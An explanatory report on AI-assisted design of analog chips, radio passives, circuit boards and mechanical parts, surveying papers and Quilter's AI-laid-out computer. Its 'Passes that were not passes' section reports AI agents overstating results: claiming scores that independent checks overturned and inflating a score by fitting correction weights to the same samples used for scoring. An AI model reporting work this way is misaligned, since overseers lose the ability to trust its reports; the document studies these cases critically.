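A circuit simulator such as SPICE combines a netlist with a mathematical model of each component. The current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out, so the simulator writes an equation for every junction and solves the equations together to find the voltages. It repeats this at each small step in time. The factory supplies the transistor models, which it fits to measurements of test devices. Because wafers vary, engineers repeat the simulation at several "corners", with typical, slow and fast transistors and often with different temperatures and supply voltages.

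The first simulation treats the wires as perfect. In a real layout, every wire has some resistance, and two neighbouring wires act as a small capacitor that passes part of one signal to the other. Engineers call these unwanted effects parasitics. For example, a circuit with a resistance of 10,000 ohms driving a load of 20 femtofarads (1 femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads) has a time constant of 0.2 nanoseconds, the product of the two, which sets how fast the voltage settles. If the wires add another 20 femtofarads, settling takes twice as long.

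Extraction software computes the parasitics from the finished layout and adds them to the netlist, and the engineer simulates the circuit again. *OPERA* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designs amplifiers, presents analog design as two nested loops. The designer adjusts component sizes in the inner loop until the circuit meets its specification. The outer loop consists of drawing the layout, extracting its parasitics, and returning to the sizes when the parasitics have changed the results. *OSIRIS* (2026), which describes a system that generates layouts as training data, calls layout a major bottleneck because experts still do much of it by trial and error.

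### What layout did to a converter

In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026), general-purpose AI agents designed an 11-bit analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number, in SKY130, an open 130nm technology. The agents wrote programs that produced the circuit and its layout, ran the simulator and checking tools, and revised their programs. The main score was the ratio of the signal to noise and distortion, in decibels (dB), where about 6 dB corresponds to one bit of precision. The target after layout was 60 dB.

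| What the agent received | Before layout | First result after layout | Final result | Area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and a reference design | 66.0 dB | 57.7 dB | 63.7 dB | 0.036 |
| Specification and a set modelling procedure | 66.8 dB | 53.9 dB | 62.0 dB | 0.055 |
| Specification only | 61.2 dB | 52.2 dB | 59.9 dB | 0.100 |

Every circuit met the target before layout and missed it afterwards, losing between 1.4 and 2.1 bits. The reference design was a version of an older converter with the factory's confidential data removed. Using it made little difference to the circuit, but the resulting layout took up about a third of the area of the layout made from the specification alone. Each row is a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

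The agent with the reference design traced its loss to the converter's capacitors. This type of converter compares the input with combinations of capacitors whose sizes double, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the largest capacitor has 512 units and the smaller ones have 511 between them. At the middle of the range, going up by one number replaces all the smaller capacitors with the largest, and the total should rise by one unit. If the wiring adds 1% to the effect of the smaller capacitors, they count as 516.1 units, and the total falls by 4.1 instead.

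The agent found this by removing one kind of parasitic at a time from the extracted netlist and simulating again. Its first layout had spread the units of the small capacitors across the array, which made their wires longer. The agent moved those units near the centre and put the largest capacitor around the outside, and the score recovered to 63.6 dB.

In the design by the agent that worked from the specification alone, wiring lengthened one conversion from 62 to 104 nanoseconds, over the limit of 97.7. A capacitance difference of half a femtofarad between the two sides of the comparator, which determines the larger of two voltages, shifted its threshold by up to 35 millivolts. One step of an 11-bit converter with a 1.8-volt range is less than a millivolt.

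### Passes that were not passes

The agents also reported successes that independent checks overturned. They first reported 67.0 dB for the layout made from the reference design, but the correct figure was 57.7 dB. The extraction step had treated the capacitance between signal wires as capacitance to ground, which left out the interference that was degrading performance. In another run, a helper agent claimed 61.8 dB after calculating new weights for the bits from the converter's output. A supervising agent rejected the claim because a manufactured converter would need extra circuitry to measure those weights.

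An agent from a different company worked unsupervised on a 13-bit converter. Its four sub-agents laid out parts of the circuit in parallel in 29 minutes. After extraction, the score fell from 78.5 to 67.3 dB, below the agent's own target of 74 dB. The agent identified the same capacitor wiring problem but stopped without repairing it. It also reported a score of 70.6 dB for the unchanged circuit. It got this figure by fitting six correction weights to the same 64 samples it used to compute the score.

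Agents designing a phase-locked loop, a circuit that generates a steady clock, did not optimise anything missing from the specification. With no area limit, their layout took up 1.50 square millimetres. With a limit of 0.3 square millimetres, it took up 0.279 and still met every target in typical conditions.

All of these results come from simulations that leave out mismatch, the small random differences between components drawn as identical. Mismatch could lower the score further in a converter that depends on the ratios of its capacitors. Yoshioka's main evidence therefore concerns the step from circuit to layout, and the step from layout to chip remains untested.

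### Newer sizing and layout systems

Other recent systems also rely on simulators. *EEsizer* (2025) had eight language models choose transistor sizes for six circuits, using a 180nm transistor model and at most 20 rounds of simulation. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on every attempt, while GPT-4.1 succeeded only 40% of the time on a ring oscillator. *OPERA* goes further by simulating six SKY130 amplifiers after layout, at different process corners, voltages and temperatures.

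*The Code Behind the Layout* (2026) is more useful for its checks than for its number of circuits. Its agents edit the program that draws a layout, but they can't change the component sizes, the external connections or the reference circuit. Engineers split wide transistors into parallel strips called fingers, and one check compares every finger with the intended one, because a layout with the right total width could still have the wrong devices. The layout must then meet every specification at the typical, slow and fast manufacturing corners. The system compares layouts on quality only if they pass all these checks. The corners don't cover changes in temperature or voltage, since every simulation runs at 27°C and 1.8 volts.

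Engineers also can't send factories' confidential files to a cloud model, so Yoshioka tested two openly available models on a university's own servers, with a commercial 65nm technology. Kimi K3 passed five of six tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither repaired a faulty voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms, the task closest to what an engineer does when a real chip comes back from the factory.

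### Radio chips made of pixels

At radio frequencies, the wiring affects how a circuit behaves. A 100 GHz signal has a wavelength of 3 mm in air and less inside a chip, so the voltage can differ noticeably between the two ends of a short wire. Engineers use this effect to design pieces of metal that pass, split, combine or block particular frequencies. They describe each piece by its scattering parameters, which specify how much of a wave entering one connection, or port, comes out of each of the others and how much its timing shifts.

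Designers usually start with a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions through slow trial runs or expert judgement, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, which produced that paper, instead uses inverse design, in which the designer specifies the scattering parameters and a program searches for a shape that has them. The group published a general version of the method in *Nature Communications* in 2024, with Emir Ali Karahan as first author. According to James (2025), the aim is to cut the time and cost of designing wireless chips.

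The shape is a grid of small squares, each either metal or empty. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta use such a grid for antennas because it can take almost any form. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2^256 patterns, about 10^77, most of which no engineer would think to draw.

An electromagnetic simulator can compute any pattern's behaviour from Maxwell's equations, but it is slow. The group therefore trains a neural network on simulated examples as a surrogate that predicts a pattern's scattering parameters directly. A search program then tries many patterns on the network and keeps those whose predicted parameters are closest to the target.

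If the simulator takes five minutes per pattern and the network takes a millisecond, searching 100,000 patterns would take one computer 347 days with the simulator and less than two minutes with the network. Simulating 50,000 training examples for the network would first take 174 computer-days. But the group can run these simulations in parallel and reuse the network for every new target on the same grid and technology, so the average computing time per design falls with each use.

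As with floorplans and the proxy cost, a search this large will tend to find patterns that the network overrates, but here the problem is much easier to correct. The designer can run the full simulator on the best 20 patterns, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each, and discard any that the network overrated. Only measuring a finished chip can reveal errors in the simulator itself, such as the wrong thickness for a metal layer.

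### Predictions compared with measurements

Sengupta's group has used the method for complete power amplifiers, which combine the metal shapes with transistors. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio circuits, cites two examples. One is a silicon-germanium amplifier whose maximum output power stays above half its peak from 30 to 94 GHz, a very wide range for an amplifier. The other is a paper on amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz from the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, which normally requires measurements of manufactured chips.

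In *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas*, Ayebe and Maaskant used a learned surrogate to design four-port antennas and then built prototypes. Measurements of the prototypes agreed closely with the predictions of both the surrogate and the simulator. The table converts the measured figures into plainer terms.

| Measured quantity | Result | Meaning |
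|---|---|---|
| Return loss | More than 10 dB | Less than a tenth of the power bounces back from a port |
| Isolation between ports | Up to 36.25 dB | At best, about 1 part in 4,200 of the power leaks into another port |
| Gain at 6.2 GHz | 7.7 dBi | 5.9 times the strength of an antenna that radiates equally in all directions |

Close agreement is plausible for such structures because they contain only metal and insulator, which Maxwell's equations describe very accurately. An amplifier is a harder test because its transistors heat up and distort strong signals, and a factory's models of them are less dependable near the highest frequencies at which they work. Researchers also build only the designs that did well in simulation, so a few prototypes give little evidence of how often the method fails.

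*Alpha-RF* (2026) replaces the search with reinforcement learning. It trains a policy on a neural simulator to propose a radio filter in seconds, a task that took engineers hours. The filters matched or beat those of experienced engineers. The reward comes from a learned model, so checking the final proposals with an exact simulator is as important as it is for the pixel search. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) applies pixel shapes to a type of amplifier that combines two amplifiers and saves power by turning one off when the signal is weak.

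### A circuit evolved on one physical chip

Measuring every candidate on real hardware would avoid simulator errors. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did this in the 1990s with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells a computer can quickly rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It used 100 cells in one corner of the chip and had no clock or external parts to time the signal (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

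A string of 1,800 bits set the function and wiring of the cells. Thompson used a genetic algorithm that started from 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It then copied the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the better ones. Each test used five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

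Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations takes about 14 days at five seconds per circuit, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect to Thompson on an oscilloscope.

Thompson had to revise the score before the search worked. An early version checked only whether the output was above the level that counts as a logical 1, and it failed because it didn't reward small improvements. A later version, though based on measurements of physical circuits, slightly favored circuits that simply connected the input to the output, because of tiny differences in how the equipment measured the two tones. The search got stuck on these useless circuits until Thompson scaled the two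 averages by constants that differ by less than 1%.

Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered in the final circuit. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They probably acted on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electric and magnetic fields. The circuit's timing also relied on some analog property of the chip, and later attempts to reproduce it in simulation and with separate components failed.

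When Thompson loaded the same circuit into another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. The circuit worked perfectly only within the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution, and its output flickered at 43°C and 23.5°C. The search had tested circuits only in one corner of one chip at the temperature of one laboratory, so it did not favor circuits that would work under other conditions.

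### An oscillator that was a radio

The second well-known case went wrong in a different way. Paul Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in any arrangement, and used evolution to look for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. The target was 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score for any signal above 60 Hz as

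amplitude + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − average frequency|)

where k is a constant weight. The ratio of lowest to highest frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last term rewards being close to the target. Below 60 Hz a circuit scored only for amplitude, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply would not count as oscillation.

Layzell added the amplitude term because random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to improve on. The term rewarded any strong output, including noise. Of 20 runs, ten produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some of the other circuits scored well while producing only a weak, unstable signal. They were amplifiers, and they appear to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The equipment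 took 20 samples over two milliseconds, and the radio signals stayed steady long enough to score well.

Swapping the transistors in the genuine oscillators for others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only with the oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to ground.

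Thompson's circuit did the task it was scored on, but only under conditions too narrow to be useful. The evolved radio did not do its task, and got its score because the formula did not distinguish an oscillator from a receiver. Both experiments avoided simulator error by measuring real hardware, but this could not make up for what the experimenters had left out of their tests.

### Scoring on several chips and temperatures

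Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips of the same type, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Suppose one circuit scores 1.00 on one chip and 0.93 on any other, while a second circuit scores 0.98 on all of them. The first would rank higher if both were tested only on that one chip. Over ten chips including that one, the first averages 0.937 and the second 0.98, so the search would keep the second.

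Gordon and Bentley's review *On Evolvable Hardware* describes a smaller version that Thompson tried. He continued evolving the population on five FPGAs held at the limits of the permitted conditions, and some robustness emerged in four of five cases. In another experiment under varied conditions, Thompson also supplied a 6 MHz clock that the circuits were free to ignore. The circuit that emerged used the clock, and an ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. Varying the conditions had steered the search towards the kind of circuit engineers design, although the rules did not require it.

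A wider test reveals a circuit's dependence only on conditions that vary during the test. Ten boards in the same laboratory would all have picked up signals from the same computers, so Thompson's proposal would probably not have caught the evolved radio. To catch it, Layzell would have needed to switch the computers off, shield the board or sample the output for longer. Testing each design on several chips is also easy with FPGAs, which a computer can rewire thousands of times, but a custom radio chip has to be manufactured again for every new design.

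Changing the temperature or the process corner in simulation takes only computing time, but every trial shares the simulator's errors. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analog circuits in SPICE that nobody could build, because the simulated components carried impossibly large currents. In each generation, Adrian Stoica and colleagues tested some circuits in simulation and others in hardware, so that a design had to work in both to survive for long.

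## Circuit-board layout and the design rule check

Most chips end up on a printed circuit board, a flat sheet that holds a product's components and the copper that connects them. The main automatic test of a board's layout is the design rule check, which takes seconds. Like the check for chips, it covers only geometry, but boards also fail because of noise, heat and radio interference.

### Placing, routing and checking

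A board designer starts from a schematic, a drawing that shows which component pins must connect. Each group of connected pins is called a net. The designer places the components on the board and then routes it by drawing copper traces between the metal contacts (pads) of each net. Two traces on the same copper layer can't cross, so a blocked trace has to go around the other one or change layers through a via, a plated hole. Simple boards have two copper layers, and a small computer may need eight.

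Each factory has limits on what it can make reliably, and the designer enters them in the design software as rules. The rules set the narrowest trace, the smallest gap between copper of different nets (the clearance), the size of vias and the distance to the board's edge. Suppose the clearance is 0.15 mm, and two traces on different nets, each 0.2 mm wide, run with their centres 0.3 mm apart. The gap between them is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 mm, so the software reports a violation.

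Another automatic test, the electrical rule check, finds faults in the schematic such as an unconnected pin. *DRCY* (2026), which describes language-model agents that review designs, lists connection errors that reviewers still have to look for, such as a swapped pair of pins or a voltage above a component's limit. To find them, a reviewer compares every connection with the component's datasheet, which can exceed 100 pages. *High Speed PCB Design Review*, a guide from the board-design software maker Altium, recommends simulating fast signals because the design rule check finds mainly manufacturing problems.

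### A board that passes every rule and malfunctions

A chip draws a sudden burst of current when many of its outputs switch together. Its power supply is usually too far away to respond at once, so designers put a small smoothing capacitor beside each power pin as a local store of charge. The distance matters because every trace has inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. The voltage lost along a trace equals the trace's inductance multiplied by the rate at which the current changes.

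Suppose a chip runs on 3.3 volts, tolerates a 5% dip (0.165 volts), and draws an extra 0.1 amps within 5 nanoseconds. A common rough figure for a trace's inductance is 1 nanohenry per millimetre.

capacitor 2 mm away: 2 nH × 0.1 A ÷ 5 ns = 0.04 volts

capacitor 30 mm away: 30 nH × 0.1 A ÷ 5 ns = 0.6 volts

The dip is harmless with the nearer capacitor, but with the farther one the supply falls to 2.7 volts and the chip may reset or misread a signal. Both layouts pass the rule check because they connect the capacitor to the right nets, with traces of legal width and clearance. A short bench test might also miss the fault if few outputs switch at once. In a guide to designing a similar computer board, Altium calls a simulation of the power supply mandatory and says it must include these capacitors and the layout's geometry.

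Researchers can write some of this knowledge into a reward. Lim (2026), in *Component Centric Placement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to arrange small components around a central chip, with a higher reward for placing each one near its power pin and without overlaps. On five of nine small boards, the best version needed less wire than the human placement. But Lim also counted six overlapping components and 16 routing conflicts across the nine boards, so the reward did not guarantee a usable layout.

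### PCBWorld and its shared test

Learned routers had long done worse than ordinary routing software. In *PCBWORLD*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2026) blame how researchers had set up the task. In some systems, the program draws each trace one grid square at a time. A 50 mm trace on a 0.1 mm grid then takes 500 moves, and the program struggles to learn which of them earned the reward. One such system collapsed on grids of 100 by 100 squares and another at 200 by 200. In other systems, an existing router draws the traces and the learned part only makes choices such as which net goes first, so the existing router limits how good the result can be.

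The group, from LG AI Research, instead gave learning systems control of KiCad, a free board-design program. The system picks a net, a starting pad and the next point from a list that KiCad offers. KiCad then draws the trace, pushing other traces aside or going around them, and reports the new state of the board and any violations. The reward is the improvement in a score, which falls with each violation, the total trace length and the number of vias. The first few violations lower the score most, so the system gains a lot by removing the last one.

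Like the wirelength term in chip floorplanning, this reward weights every millimetre equally, so an extra 28 mm lowers the reward as much on the trace to a smoothing capacitor as on the trace to an indicator light.

For the shared test, Song and colleagues collected 679 real open-source boards and removed their traces, leaving the components in place. A router's result counts as clean only if it makes every connection with no violations. The table shows the share of clean boards among the paper's 99 small boards (up to 31 pads) and ten medium boards (up to 100 pads). Song and colleagues report the best of five tries, and *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reprints the Song group's results for a single try.

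| Router | Small boards, best of five | Small boards, one try | Medium boards, best of five | Medium boards, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting (rule-based) | 80% | 75% | 78% | 64% |
| KiCadRoutingTools (rule-based, same result every time) | 74% | 74% | 20% | 20% |
| RL policy | 86% | 68% | 45% | 21% |
| RL policy without KiCad's auto-complete | 94% | 81% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | 65% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

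Taking the best of several tries is reasonable here because the design rule check is exact and takes seconds, so the user can identify which results are clean. In chip floorplanning, by contrast, the proxy cost is only a rough guide to which layout is best. Five tries helped the RL policies more than Freerouting because the policies' results vary more between tries.

The RL policies did well on small boards but fell far behind Freerouting on medium ones. They were trained only on artificial boards with 8 to 21 pads, so the medium boards were much larger than any in their training. GPT-5.4, which had no training in routing, finished 65% of the small boards cleanly when it got feedback from KiCad after every step, compared with 19% when it had to plan all its steps in advance and 2% when it wrote the coordinates of the copper directly. It took nearly four minutes per small board, compared with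 about two seconds for the first RL policy.

### CADET's boards with worked solutions

The other obstacle was a lack of training data. Companies rarely release routed boards, and public collections hold only about a thousand each. Public boards also show only the finished copper, not the steps the designer took. *CADET* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, solves this by building boards and their solutions together.

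Their program first samples a board size, a number of nets and a set of design rules from statistics of 142 real boards. It then adds one pad at a time. For each new pad, it searches for a series of KiCad operations that connects the pad to its net without violating the design rules. If it finds one, it keeps the pad and records the operations; if not, it tries the pad somewhere else. The finished board therefore comes with a complete solution. The program replays every solution in a fresh copy of KiCad and discards the boards on which the replay fails, less than 1% of the total. One 56-core server made the 100,000 boards in about 146 hours.

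The researchers trained a policy to imitate the recorded steps and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They tested it on the 99 small boards and on 141 medium ones.

| Router | Clean medium boards | Connections made on medium boards | Clean small boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone, on the new boards | 38.0% | 92.0% | 80.2% |
| Imitation alone | 43.1% | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| CADET (imitation, then RL), one try | 67.2% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
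| CADET, best of three | 79.8% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Freerouting, one try | 65.6% | 96.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra as an agent, one try | 56.0% | 86.0% | 83.8% |

On a single try, CADET and Freerouting perform about equally well on medium boards, since the gap of 1.6 points is about two boards out of 141. CADET takes 15.5 seconds per board and Freerouting takes 45.6, so CADET can make three tries in about the same time and keep the best result.

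Freerouting's failed boards are easier for an engineer to finish by hand, though. Freerouting misses 3.2% of connections overall, all of them on the 34.4% of boards where it fails, so a failed board lacks about 9% of its connections on average. The same calculation gives about 25% for CADET. CADET also uses more than twice as many vias as Freerouting, which add cost and take up space on every layer they pass through. Song and colleagues think the policy learned from its perfect examples to keep trying to route a difficult net, which produces more clean boards but can leave other nets unconnected.

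The artificial boards closely match the real ones in size, density and trace width. But the program chooses each pad's position partly by whether it can connect that pad, and the pads don't belong to a working circuit. No pad is a power pin that needs a capacitor nearby, so a policy can learn from the examples to obey the design rules but not to keep the supply voltage steady.

### A language model that revises the plan

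PCBRouteAgent, also from November 2026, instead uses an ordinary program to plan which pads to join, in what order and through which parts of the board. KiCad's router carries out the plan. A language model changes the plan only when the router gets stuck, using pictures of the board and reports of the failed attempts.

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, the system cleanly finished 94.9% of the small boards, all ten medium boards and four of the ten large boards (those with more than 100 pads). Without the language model, it finished 53.5% of the small boards and none of the others. Freerouting finished three of the ten large boards. The result on the medium boards includes some repeated requests after the model failed to respond properly, and a clean-up step for awkward angles.

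Zhang and colleagues used the agent with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 to route all 247 test boards for $4.77 in model fees, about two cents each. The same model in PCBWorld's step-by-step set-up cost $20.72 and produced far fewer clean boards.

Learned systems have therefore caught up with the best open-source router on two-layer boards of up to 100 pads, and probably passed it. The size of the lead is uncertain because Freerouting scored 75% in one paper and 82% in another on the same 99 small boards. None of these papers tests the commercial routers that many companies use. Large boards remain difficult, and CADET was not tested on any.

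A board can also pass the design rule check and still have electrical faults. Zhang and colleagues found fully connected boards on which their agent had ignored differential pairs. A differential pair is two traces that carry opposite copies of one signal and should run side by side so that interference affects both equally. If the traces run too far apart, each can still satisfy the design rules by itself.

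### Quilter's computer

In December 2025 Quilter, which sells board-layout software, announced what it called the world's first computer designed by AI. I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World’s First Computer Designed by AI* (2025) reprints the press release, which reports that one engineer went from schematic to factory files in less than a week. Quilter's *Project Speedrun* reports 843 components on two boards, 27 hours of computing, and 38.5 hours of human work instead of the 428 hours that professional designers quoted.

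"Designed by AI" is too broad a description of Quilter's computer. NXP, which makes the processor, publishes the full design of a computer built around it, and Quilter kept that schematic so that any failure would come from the layout. According to Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), engineers also fixed the positions of the connectors and assigned each group of components to a region of the board. They marked the signals that needed special treatment and made sure the software could recognise the smoothing capacitors. The software therefore had information about the circuit that a design rule check lacks.

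On the larger board, the baseboard, the software placed just over 500 components and completed 98.4% of the routing. People gave the software more help with the small module that holds the processor and memory. Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that they copied the component positions from NXP's design and routed the most delicate connections around the processor by hand. Quilter's developers then ran the software on the module every night and improved it after each result, until completion rose from 60–70% to 98.7%. That final figure is therefore a poor guide to how the software would do on an unfamiliar board. The software also needed traces and gaps of about 0.05 mm on the module, compared with about 0.08 mm in the human design, so the board required a more demanding manufacturing process.

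Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes how engineers spent the 38.5 hours correcting the raw layouts, which had already passed the design rule check. The software had matched the lengths of fast signal traces without counting the delay through vias, so engineers adjusted the lengths again. They also enlarged the copper areas that carry power. On the baseboard, they moved an inductor right next to the voltage converter it serves, which meant shifting several neighbouring components. Like the distant capacitor, the inductor's original position was a weakness that the design rule check had missed. The 38.5 hours covers only these corrections, not the preparation or the hand routing on the module, and the 428 hours is a quotation for work that was not carried out.

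### What the working boards show

Quilter built the corrected layouts, and its article *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the computer started Linux on its first power-up with the memory at full speed. It then handled a camera, high-definition video and a network connection at the same time. A faulty memory layout would probably have shown up in these tests. The article also lists the remaining work, including heat measurements, radio-interference scans, margin tests on the fast signals, and long-term reliability tests. This work mostly covers properties that a design rule check leaves out.

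The closest thing to an outside check is a review by Sierra Circuits, the company that manufactured the boards. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026), which a Sierra executive co-wrote, lists 58 questions that Sierra's engineers raised before production. Forty-eight concerned documents, parts lists and the supply of components. Most of the ten about the physical design arose because Sierra's reviewers applied the rules for its standard process to boards that needed its finest one, which illustrates that the result of a rule check depends on the rules someone enters. Sierra also calculated that some traces on the module's outer layers would have an impedance of 62 ohms instead of the intended 50, which the engineers accepted because they judged the signals could tolerate it. Sierra has a commercial interest in the project's success, and its review concerned whether it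 could make the boards rather than how well they would perform.

Sierra made ten of each board, and all ten pairs ran. If one pair in four were faulty, all ten would still work about 6% of the time, so the test rules out only a high rate of faulty units. One computer ran for three months without a restart. A machine that crashed at random once a month on average would run that long without crashing about 5% of the time, so the run is good evidence against monthly crashes but weak evidence of the years of reliability a product needs.

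All ten pairs share one layout, so they count as a single success and can't show how often the software produces a layout that works. The developers had also tuned their software to handle this design. The success is less remarkable than it looks beside Quilter's estimate, repeated by VentureBeat, that only about 10% of first board versions work. First versions often fail because of a mistake in the schematic, and this schematic was already proven.

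Quilter's project is easier to check than most commercial claims. Quilter's *Design Files* offers the starting files, the raw layouts and the corrected ones for download, so an outside engineer could simulate the layouts or have them built. The project also has a human layout for comparison, which Google's manufactured TPUs lack. The programme for Quilter's *AI‑Designed Computer System*, a live demonstration scheduled for March 2026, lists copies of NXP's own design that Sierra had built, and tests that pair each Quilter board with its NXP counterpart. Measuring supply noise, temperature and radio emissions on both versions would show whether the software's layout is as good as the human one. Neither Quilter nor anyone else appears to have published those measurements.

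## Mechanical parts and machines judged by simulation

Whether a bracket or a bicycle frame will hold depends on the forces on it in use, so it can't be checked against a list of largely standard limits, as a circuit board's copper geometry can in seconds. Engineers instead calculate how the part will respond before anyone makes it. Machine learning systems for mechanical design get most of their feedback from the same calculations.

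### From a CAD file to a stress figure

Engineers build up a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software through a series of operations, such as drawing a rectangle, thickening it into a plate and drilling a hole. Language models write these operations as code. In CadQuery, a free library for the Python programming language, the line

`cq.Workplane("XY").box(80, 60, 10).faces(">Z").workplane().hole(22)`

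makes a plate of 80 by 60 by 10 mm with a 22 mm hole through its middle. CAD programs exchange finished shapes as STEP files, a standard format that records exact surfaces and, for an assembly, where each part sits.

Finite element analysis (FEA) needs more than the shape. It needs a mesh, which divides the part into small blocks, and the stiffness and strength of the material. It also needs the supports (the surfaces that can't move) and the loads (the forces on the part and the places where they act). Engineers call one set of loads and supports a load case. The software then solves

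K u = f

where f lists the forces at the corners of the blocks, u lists how far each corner moves, and K describes the stiffness of the whole mesh. From these movements the software works out how much each block has stretched or sheared, and therefore the stress inside it.

A coarse mesh can miss a narrow peak of stress, but halving the size of the mesh blocks in a solid part makes eight times as many. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the calculated stress rises without limit as the mesh gets finer. Mistakes in the load case are harder to spot, because the software solves whatever problem it receives and the answer looks just as precise when the loads are wrong.

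A serious specification therefore lists several load cases. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a steel-tube frame for a single-seat off-road vehicle. The stress must not exceed 246.7 megapascals (MPa) in any of four load cases, and the frame may move at most 25 mm at the driver's helmet. It must also bear 1.5 times the load of a rollover without buckling (suddenly bending out of shape).

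### A beam that gets lighter and weaker

Take a beam that sticks out from a wall and carries a weight at its free end. If the weight is P, the length L, the width b and the height h, the highest bending stress is

6PL / (bh²)

Suppose a program earns a higher reward for a lighter beam, provided the stress stays the same. The stress depends on the width times the square of the height, so doubling the height lets the program cut the width to a quarter without changing the stress. The new cross-section has half the area (2 × 1/4), so the beam has half the mass. The reward doesn't prevent the program from repeating this change.

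Stiffness against a sideways push depends on hb³, which falls to 2 × (1/4)³ = 1/32 of its original value. The table is for a one-metre steel beam carrying 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 100 kg. Its last two columns come from standard beam formulas.

| Width × height (mm) | Mass (kg) | Bending stress (MPa) | Sideways movement under a 50-newton push | Downward load that makes the beam twist and buckle |
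|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 60 | 9.4 | 83 | 2 mm | About 35,000 newtons |
| 5 × 120 | 4.7 | 83 | 67 mm | About 1,200 newtons |
| 1.25 × 240 | 2.4 | 83 | Too large for the formula | About 39 newtons |

The third beam has the best reward but would collapse under 4% of its intended load. A more accurate simulator would not help, because the stress of 83 MPa is correct for the problem the program solved. A limit on downward movement would not help either, because the beam's vertical stiffness doubles with each step.

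The missing load case is a sideways force at the free end. If a 50-newton sideways push is added and the limit stays at 83 MPa, the first step already fails, because the sideways bending stress rises from 12.5 to 100 MPa. Engineers would also set a minimum width or run a separate buckling analysis, since an ordinary stress calculation doesn't check for buckling.

### Neural networks and classical topology optimisation

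Topology optimisation chooses the whole shape of a part. The software divides a space into small cells and decides which to fill, usually to get the stiffest structure from a fixed amount of material. The standard method, called SIMP, gives each cell a density between 0 and 1 and makes in-between values add little stiffness for the material they use. It repeatedly runs a finite element analysis (FEA) and shifts material to where it adds the most stiffness. The usual score is compliance, which measures how much the structure deforms under its load, so lower is better.

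A structure optimised for one exact load can fail under a slightly different one. Woldseth, Aage and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, optimised a structure for a load pointing straight down and got a single vertical bar with a compliance of 7.3. When they tilted the load by about half a degree, the compliance rose to 1.6 billion, which means the structure collapsed. Optimising for the tilted load added a thin second bar. The two-bar structure had a compliance of 7.6 under the tilted load, and its compliance under the vertical load was less than 2% higher than the single bar's.

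Because a grid of densities resembles a picture, many researchers had trained image networks to draw the optimised structure in one step, without FEA. This is difficult because, as the tilted load shows, a tiny change in the problem can call for a different structure, so a network can't safely infer the answer from similar examples. Woldseth and colleagues found few real breakthroughs. Some networks drew bars with gaps or left out material where the load acted. Many papers reported only the average error per cell, which hardly changes when a gap of one or two cells ruins a structure.

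The review also counted the cost of the training data, using a break-even number:

break-even = cost of training ÷ (cost of one classical run − cost of one use of the network)

One group generated 333,000 optimised designs to train and validate its network, so engineers would have to use it on more than 333,000 similar problems before it saved any computing.

*Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of narrow training sets by using 2.2 million optimised structures, most of them with random shapes, supports and loads. Its network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a layout remains. On an older benchmark with only 42 arrangements of supports, the compliance of its designs was on average 1.74% worse than that of SIMP's designs.

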